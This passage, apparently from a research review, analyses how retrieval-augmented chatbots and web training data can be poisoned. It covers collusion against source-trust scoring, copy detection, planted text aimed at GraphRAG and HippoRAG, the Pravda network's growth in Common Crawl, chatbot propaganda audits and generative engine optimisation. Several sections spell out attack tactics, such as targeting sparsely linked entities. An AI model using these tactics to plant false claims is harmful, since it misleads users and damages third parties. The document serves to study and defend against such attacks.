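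Hwang and colleagues didn't test collusion, but a short calculation suggests that four colluders would outrank five good sources by giving the same false answer to every test question. The good sources each cover 60% of the questions and get 90% of those right, so on average only 2.7 of them give the correct answer to a question. In the first round, the colluders win about three-quarters of the questions outright. This raises their weights far above those of the good sources, and they win every question from the second round on. Their final weights are 9 × 1 − 1 = 8 each, while each good source ends up with 9 × 0 − 1 = −1. RA-RAG would then put the four colluders first whenever a user asked a question.

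RA-RAG did well on real sources when it checked claims by two politicians and a news account on X against Google News results. It estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of their claims were true, while fact-checkers' verdicts and manual checks gave 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. Google chose the articles in this test, which provided most of the protection against planted pages. The researchers add that specialised topics have too few sources for cross-checking, and a few planted pages could most easily form a majority on those topics.

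Other scoring rules try to reward something better than agreement. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a group of sources that all made the same vague statements. Majority scoring rated them the most reliable. The paper's own rule, a form of peer prediction, gave them very low scores because it rewards sources for useful information and not just for agreeing. This works well against empty agreement, but colluders who tell the same specific lie are harder to counter because their answers do carry information about each other's.

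PageRank has a similar role in *ClaimTrust* (Qian, Li and Wang, 2025), a system that extracts claims from documents, compares them and computes trust scores from those comparisons. If each new document starts with a small score it can pass on, as a new page does under ordinary PageRank, a group of new documents could act as a link farm by supporting the same document.

### Whether copying gives colluders away

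Researchers in truth discovery have long known that sources can agree because one copied another. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed detecting this copying from shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake.

They turn this into a probability. Suppose sources make errors 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Each answer that two sources both give then changes the odds that one copied the other:

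| The two sources give | Odds of copying are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.2 |

Two shared errors are therefore enough to outweigh several differences. Once the method suspects copying, it counts the copier's vote for much less.

Identifying the copiers and identifying the false answers each depend on the other, so the method alternates between the two until the results settle. In a simulation with many copiers, methods that weighted sources by accuracy without looking for copying did worse than a simple vote, because copied errors made the copiers look accurate.

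Dong and colleagues also tested deliberate collusion. They added liars to 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent, and counted how many liars it took to make the method accept false values. In each group of liars, the others copied some or all of one liar's answers on other questions and picked the rest at random.

| Accuracy of the model liar on other questions | Share copied by the rest | Values to falsify | Liars needed |
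|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 100% | 80% | 5 | More than 700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | At most 100 |

Copy detection stops groups of sources that agree on everything, but it fails against four sources that are mostly accurate, differ a little on other matters and share a single lie. Each additional shared lie is more evidence that they are copying, which explains why five lies require more than 700 such sources. The group in the last row avoids detection because its members differ so much on other matters that they look independent.

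This is a weak barrier against someone who wants to spread one false claim about one rival's kettle. It would do more against a campaign with dozens of claims, unless its sites differ on many other points.

On real data with no known attacker, looking for copies was worthwhile. The researchers compared author lists for computer science books from 877 online bookshops and checked 100 books against their covers:

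| Method | Correct author lists | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 0.2 seconds |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% | 1.1 seconds |
| Copy detection | 83% | 28 seconds |
| Both | 87% | 186 seconds |

The computing time is an obstacle at the scale of the web. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that accounting for copying can slow truth discovery by a factor of ten to a hundred, and they propose faster methods.

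Author lists are also easy to compare, whereas a model in a RAG system first has to extract the claims from prose, and a claim may be reworded many times on the way. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that a system of several AI agents can create false agreement without any attacker. If one agent summarises a page, another translates it and a third criticises the summary, the system counts three reports even though they all come from one source. Shared errors could still reveal the connection, but only if the system tracks where each report came from or has enough other claims to compare.

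### Graphs built from the text

Some retrieval systems rank with a graph whose links aren't hyperlinks. In GraphRAG, a language model reads the documents and extracts entities, such as companies and products, and the relations between them. GraphRAG joins these into a graph and divides it into communities of closely related entities.

The attack from *PoisonedRAG* works less well against GraphRAG. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) attributes this partly to GraphRAG comparing the question with its own descriptions of entities instead of the original passages. The system rewords or shortens text while building the graph, so wording that an attacker has fitted to the question may not survive.

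Another reason, according to *KEPo* (2026), is that ordinary planted passages tend to form small, isolated parts of the graph, which rank low. The paper's attack presents the false claim as a later development of facts already in the graph, so the planted text connects to them. This worked better than earlier attacks on both GraphRAG and ordinary RAG.

Isolation helps a densely linked group of pages under HITS, but it hurts a planted claim in GraphRAG because the claim needs a connection to established facts. Similarly, a new site needs a link from a crawled page before Common Crawl can find it. In GraphRAG, the attacker can make the connection alone by writing about an entity that is already in the graph.

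This matters even more for HippoRAG, a 2024 system that ranks passages with personalised PageRank. It also builds a graph of entities, but its random surfer keeps returning to the entities named in the question. Passages rank high if they mention entities the surfer visits often.

On the web, a spammer can't edit the trusted page from which the surfer starts. But HippoRAG takes its starting points from the user's question, and anyone who can add text to the database can write sentences about them. If somebody asks about a kettle, a planted sentence linking that kettle to a fire may lead the surfer directly to the false claim.

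Nobody seems to have tested a link farm against this kind of ranking, but one would do best by targeting entities with few existing links, because the surfer's steps from an entity are divided among all its links. Assuming all links count equally, if a well-known brand has 20 links in the graph and planted text adds five, a fifth of the surfer's steps from that brand go to the planted entities. If an obscure brand has only two links, adding the same five sends 71% of the steps to the planted entities.

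## Observation: link building and planted pages in real campaigns

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, is one of the best-documented campaigns that may be targeting AI. Common Crawl has stored tens of thousands of the network's pages, and hundreds of outside sites link to the network. Chatbots seldom cite it on broad topics, but at least one did so repeatedly on narrow questions that few other pages answer. Nobody has shown that the links led Common Crawl to store the pages or chatbots to cite them.

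### The Pravda network

The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites have names such as NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com. They publish almost nothing original and mostly copy or translate posts from Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts about 150 sites in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counts 87 in *Link by link* (2025).

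The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The group concluded from this mismatch that the articles were probably meant for AI models.

The evidence for that motive is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but it doesn't say that he runs the network. Another possible explanation for publishing so many articles without readers is that the volume impresses whoever pays for them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

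### From 37 pages to 40,000

In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of propaganda in Common Crawl. In November 2024, Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from news-pravda.com, the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab thinks this probably happened because the domain had become more valuable to the crawler. It thinks the site's sitemap and its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, also contributed.

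Under the page limits described earlier, even an unknown domain could have 1,000 URLs in a single crawl in 2022, so a site with 37 pages in the whole archive had not reached its limit. Before November 2024, the crawler either hadn't discovered the other pages or hadn't selected them.

The limit could have mattered later. If the 40,000 pages came from a year of monthly crawls, the average was about 3,300 per crawl, more than three times the minimum allowance. If the 2022 limits still applied, the domain must have ranked above the lowest group, though not necessarily near the top.

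A sitemap alone doesn't explain the increase. DFRLab found that the sitemap grew much faster than the number of archived pages, so the crawler was leaving out most of the pages listed. A better rank also makes the crawler more likely to sample a site's sitemap, and a site that constantly publishes new articles may benefit from the crawler's bonus for new URLs.

Common Crawl's rankings are public, so it should be possible to check whether the domain's rank rose. According to Burns, the independent rank checker mentioned earlier covers the top 10 million domains in each of five periods from 2023 to 2025, and Common Crawl publishes the complete rankings for download. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) also describes a page that plots a domain's harmonic centrality and PageRank over time, but the page covers only the top 1,000 domains, and news-pravda.com is very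 unlikely to be one of them.

DFRLab doesn't give the domain's rank for any date, so its explanation remains a guess. If a better rank caused the increase in captures, the rank should have improved first, because Common Crawl uses each ranking to guide its next three monthly crawls. If the rank stayed the same while captures rose, the sitemap or some change at Common Crawl would be a better explanation.

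Even an improvement at the right time wouldn't be conclusive, because a new link from an outside site both raises a domain's rank and gives the crawler a direct route to the page. One could separate these effects by comparing news-pravda.com with other sites in the network that have similar sitemaps but fewer outside links, but DFRLab reports capture counts only for the English-language site.

Forty thousand pages is fewer than two in every million that Common Crawl collects in a year. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Whether they do depends on how many other pages cover the same subjects, which DFRLab didn't count.

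It also depends on filtering. If the 40,000 pages survived as often as ordinary crawled pages did in the reconstructed pipelines, about 3,500 would get through FineWeb's filters and about 80 through DCLM's. English pages should do better than this average under FineWeb. But any developer can put news-pravda.com on a blocklist. NewsGuard objects that the network keeps adding domains, and that the same stories appear on the sites it copies from.

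### What a model could recite

To test whether propaganda in Common Crawl had reached a model, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model not yet trained to act as a chatbot. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest.

They couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. They tested older material instead:

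| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Press release by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary | Yes, number not given | Almost word for word |
| News site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
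| Articles on the sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |

The Glassbridge articles left no trace because a script loads their text after the page opens. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it stored empty pages. The press releases on the same firms' sites didn't depend on scripts. The model could even reproduce some of the firms' phone numbers.

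The Doppelgänger result is harder to explain, because the site had hundreds of times as many captures as the RT article, yet the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered the site out. DFRLab thinks the model probably learned the RT article because Common Crawl had captured it so often, but deduplication normally removes repeated captures of one page. Copies on other sites could also explain it, especially for a press release, which is written to be republished, but DFRLab didn't count them.

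DFRLab acknowledges that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model, that nobody can reconstruct a model's training data exactly from its output, and that this model is about two generations behind the leading ones. The test can also miss claims that a model has learned without memorising the article. Even if a model recites an article when given its first sentence, a chatbot may not present the article's claims as true.

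DFRLab describes successful poisoning as permanent unless the developer retrains the model from scratch, and cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model. But that experiment made models produce gibberish. Propaganda about Ukraine is more like the planted preference for one company, and instruction tuning removed most of that preference in the larger models.

### Links from outside the network

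Between July 2024 and July 2025, pages on 919 outside sites linked to articles in the Pravda network. ISD reviewed one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English:

| How the page presented the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, but without naming the operation or examining the article's bias | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
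| Only in a marginal place, such as a comment | 5% |

Thirty-four of the sites that presented the articles as credible, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, get more than a million visits a month. Some of the cited claims may be true, since the network also copies ordinary news, and ISD didn't report how many were false.

Wikipedia editors have also used the network as a source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About 79% were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, so they did little to help the English-language site that Common Crawl began to collect.

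DFRLab suspects that some of these citations were coordinated, partly because biographies of the same people cite the network in several languages. But editors often translate articles from one edition to another and copy the sources too. The Ukrainian edition cited the network heavily in articles about Russian military losses, which a Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. Many of these editors were probably just looking for local news from places that other media barely covered.

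The Wikipedia links may also help less than one would expect from such a central site, because Wikipedia labels its external links "nofollow" and Common Crawl respects that label. But if an editor copies a false claim into an article, the claim can still reach a model through the article's text.

The Pravda network's sites are under common control, which is one part of the definition of a link farm. Viginum also found that the network uses search engine optimisation. But it is not clear whether its sites link to each other to raise any site's score. ISD excluded links within the network, and neither of DFRLab's studies examined them.

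Such links would do little for the network's rank in Common Crawl anyway. Under harmonic centrality, 150 sites can add at most about 150 to a target's score. They would add less in this case because Common Crawl merges subdomains such as NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com into one domain. In the earlier example, one link from a well-connected site added 6 million to the score of a previously unreachable target.

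Most of the authority that matters here probably comes from sites that don't belong to the Russian state or to known Russian operations. Only about 5% of the sites in ISD's English sample did, and more than 75% published mainly commentary. Some of those could be unrecognised fronts, and ISD doesn't say how many of the links somebody paid for or placed on purpose.

Critics who link to the network also add to its authority, because a link in an article that exposes the network looks like any other link in the graph unless it carries the "nofollow" label. Some of the pages that ISD counted belong to NewsGuard and the Atlantic Council, which were warning readers about the network.

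The outside links appeared during the same period as the rise in Common Crawl, but this doesn't show which came first. Links may have brought the crawler to the site, or the site may have become easier to find, so that more writers linked to it. ISD suggests that the network's enormous output makes its articles easy for writers to find.

### What the chatbot audits measured

Audits of chatbots have reached very different conclusions about Russian propaganda, largely because their questions differed. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested claims from the Pravda network itself. Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025), written for ISD, used broader questions about the war in Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used newer false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes a report that he and colleagues wrote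 for the think tank Demos after testing claims from a single Russian front organisation.

| Audit | Date | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malign version | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33.6% repeated the claim, 12% linked to Pravda |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions about Russian claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% repeated the claim, 8% linked to Pravda |
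| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | 300 from 4 chatbots | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, with two links to Pravda in total |
| NPR | July 2026 | 15 recent false claims, each in a neutral and a leading version | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim |
| Demos, described by Miller | July 2026 | 50 claims from a Russian front organisation | 3,000 from 5 models | 16.6% supported the claim |

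NewsGuard's figure of about a third is the most widely quoted. A third of its prompts were malign, meaning they asked for misinformation and sometimes tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with a warning to be cautious. It doesn't give separate results for the three kinds of prompt, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary questions produce misinformation.

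Ordinary questions still sometimes led to false answers. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Four confirmed a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, although the question about it was neutral.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for using obscure ones. For their own test, they turned five of NewsGuard's claims into yes-or-no questions and added three questions about well-known claims and five about claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question eight times.

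The two audits differ less on links than on false answers. On the five claims that Alyukov and colleagues took from NewsGuard, 9% of answers linked to Pravda, against 12% in NewsGuard's audit. Links to Pravda were also a poor predictor of false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to Pravda. It may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or guessed.

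Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to gaps in coverage, which researchers call data voids. When reliable sources haven't covered a story, a chatbot that searches the web may find little except the site that made it up. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to questions about NewsGuard's claims or about claims found only in Pravda stories, and none were responses to questions about well-known claims. Copilot gave 28 of the 34, including all eight of its answers about US biological weapons laboratories in Armenia and all eight about NATO facilities in Odesa.

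They conclude that the links reflect missing information, not manipulation. If the network had succeeded in influencing chatbots generally, they would expect chatbots to link to it on many kinds of questions. They also argue that a campaign aimed at these information gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network translates everything in bulk.

This is good evidence against a broad effect, but both explanations could be true. In the retrieval experiments, planted passages worked when they matched a specific question and outnumbered the genuine ones. A campaign that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps in coverage without targeting them. Because the network's claims are often false, there may be no genuine coverage of them until a fact-checker writes some.

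Maristany de las Casas found the same pattern on broad topics, with only two links to Pravda in 300 answers about subjects such as peace talks, refugees and war crimes. The chatbots cited other Russian state-attributed sources more often. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

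One of those citations shows that a planter may need very little. When asked questions in German, Italian and Spanish, ChatGPT cited an English RT article that a little-known Azerbaijani site had reposted. The EU has sanctioned RT, but blocking RT's domain wouldn't remove a copy on another site.

None of the 2026 audits repeats NewsGuard's test of Pravda claims, so they can't show whether chatbots have become better at handling the network. NPR's test with NewsGuard had no malign prompts and used claims that had first appeared since December 2025. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

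Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. NPR set a high standard, counting an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion.

The Demos test had less favourable results. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers took the 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group but was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52% of the answers refuted the claims and another 31% used them without naming their source. Few reliable sources are likely to have discussed such obscure stories.

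The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, reported a higher figure. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes its finding that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses" to questions about global conflicts. The figure is based on which sources the chatbots cited, so it can include answers that cite a state broadcaster to contradict it.

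Gaps may have become more important as chatbots refuse fewer questions, because a chatbot that always answers has to use whatever its search finds. A NewsGuard audit of general news topics in August 2025, reposted by beSpacific as *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, found that false answers had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. Refusals had fallen from 31% to zero as chatbots gained access to the live web.

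None of these audits compared the same chatbot with and without the planted pages in its search results, so they can't show how many false answers the pages caused. The best evidence on this point is a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that models may do much better on such questions when their training data includes fact-checking articles.

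### Selling a place in AI answers

Companies want chatbots to recommend them, and an industry has grown up to help. Its work is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means making AI more likely to find, cite or summarise a page. Miller counts more than 50 GEO companies and gives a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion in 2034. Much of the work is legitimate, such as writing clearer product pages, but companies can use the same methods to plant false claims about a rival's products.

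Someone planting content can use a well-known site instead of building a new one. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false information to AI. Coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A post on Reddit immediately benefits from the site's standing, and AdNews quotes an executive at the research company Kantar who considers Reddit especially influential in GEO.

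Google's spam policy covers attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but enforcing it is harder when the planted text is an ordinary-looking post on a real forum. Search companies can also fix individual answers after a complaint. Bing stopped showing AI summaries for NPR's failed queries after NPR shared them with Microsoft. This protects the next person who asks the same question, but it also means that repeating the test will give a better result even if the underlying weakness remains.

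Some marketers now also track their clients' ranks in Common Crawl to try to influence training data. Burns lists three uses for these ranks: comparing a client with its competitors, checking whether new links have improved its rank, and choosing which sites to seek links from. He says one link from a site near the centre of the web may raise a domain's harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. The way the score is calculated supports this, but a better rank does not necessarily mean that a chatbot will mention the client more often.

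The domains that rank highest in Common Crawl, such as Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia, are also among those that chatbots cite most. Burns offers several possible reasons, including real authority, a larger share of the training data and good positions in live searches. Any of them would produce the same correlation.

Marketers have more detailed figures on live search. Burns reports preliminary results from Brie Moreau of White Light Digital Marketing, who analysed more than 2 million citations in AI answers:

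| Position in Google's results | Probability that an AI answer cites the page |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46–48% |
| 2 | About 37% |
| 10 | 19–20% |

If ranking high in ordinary search results makes a chatbot more likely to cite a page, then links can help a planted page reach the chatbot by raising its rank. This is plausible because many chatbots start from search results. But a page that answers the question well is likely both to rank high and to be cited, even if its rank doesn't cause the citation. The people reporting these figures also have an interest in them, since Moreau works in marketing and Burns works in search optimisation at the software company Intuit, as well as for Common Crawl.

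Moreau also found that lists comparing several products made up 32.5% of citations. Burns takes this as a sign that models strongly prefer such lists, but that depends on what share of the pages the models could have cited were lists. If a third were, the models would have shown no preference.

According to Burns, ChatGPT splits a question into several searches and merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion. In the usual version of this method, a page in position r of a list gets 1/(60 + r) points, and its score is the sum of its points from all the lists. A page that comes first in one list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A page that comes tenth in two lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029, and so ranks higher. If ChatGPT uses similar numbers, someone planting pages would gain more from a page that ranks fairly well in several related searches than from one that ranks first in a single search.

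Marketers could test the effect of links directly. An agency with a hundred similar new sites could get one good outside link for each of fifty, chosen at random, and then count how many pages Common Crawl stores from each of the hundred sites and how often chatbots cite each one. Choosing at random would rule out the possibility that better sites attract more links.
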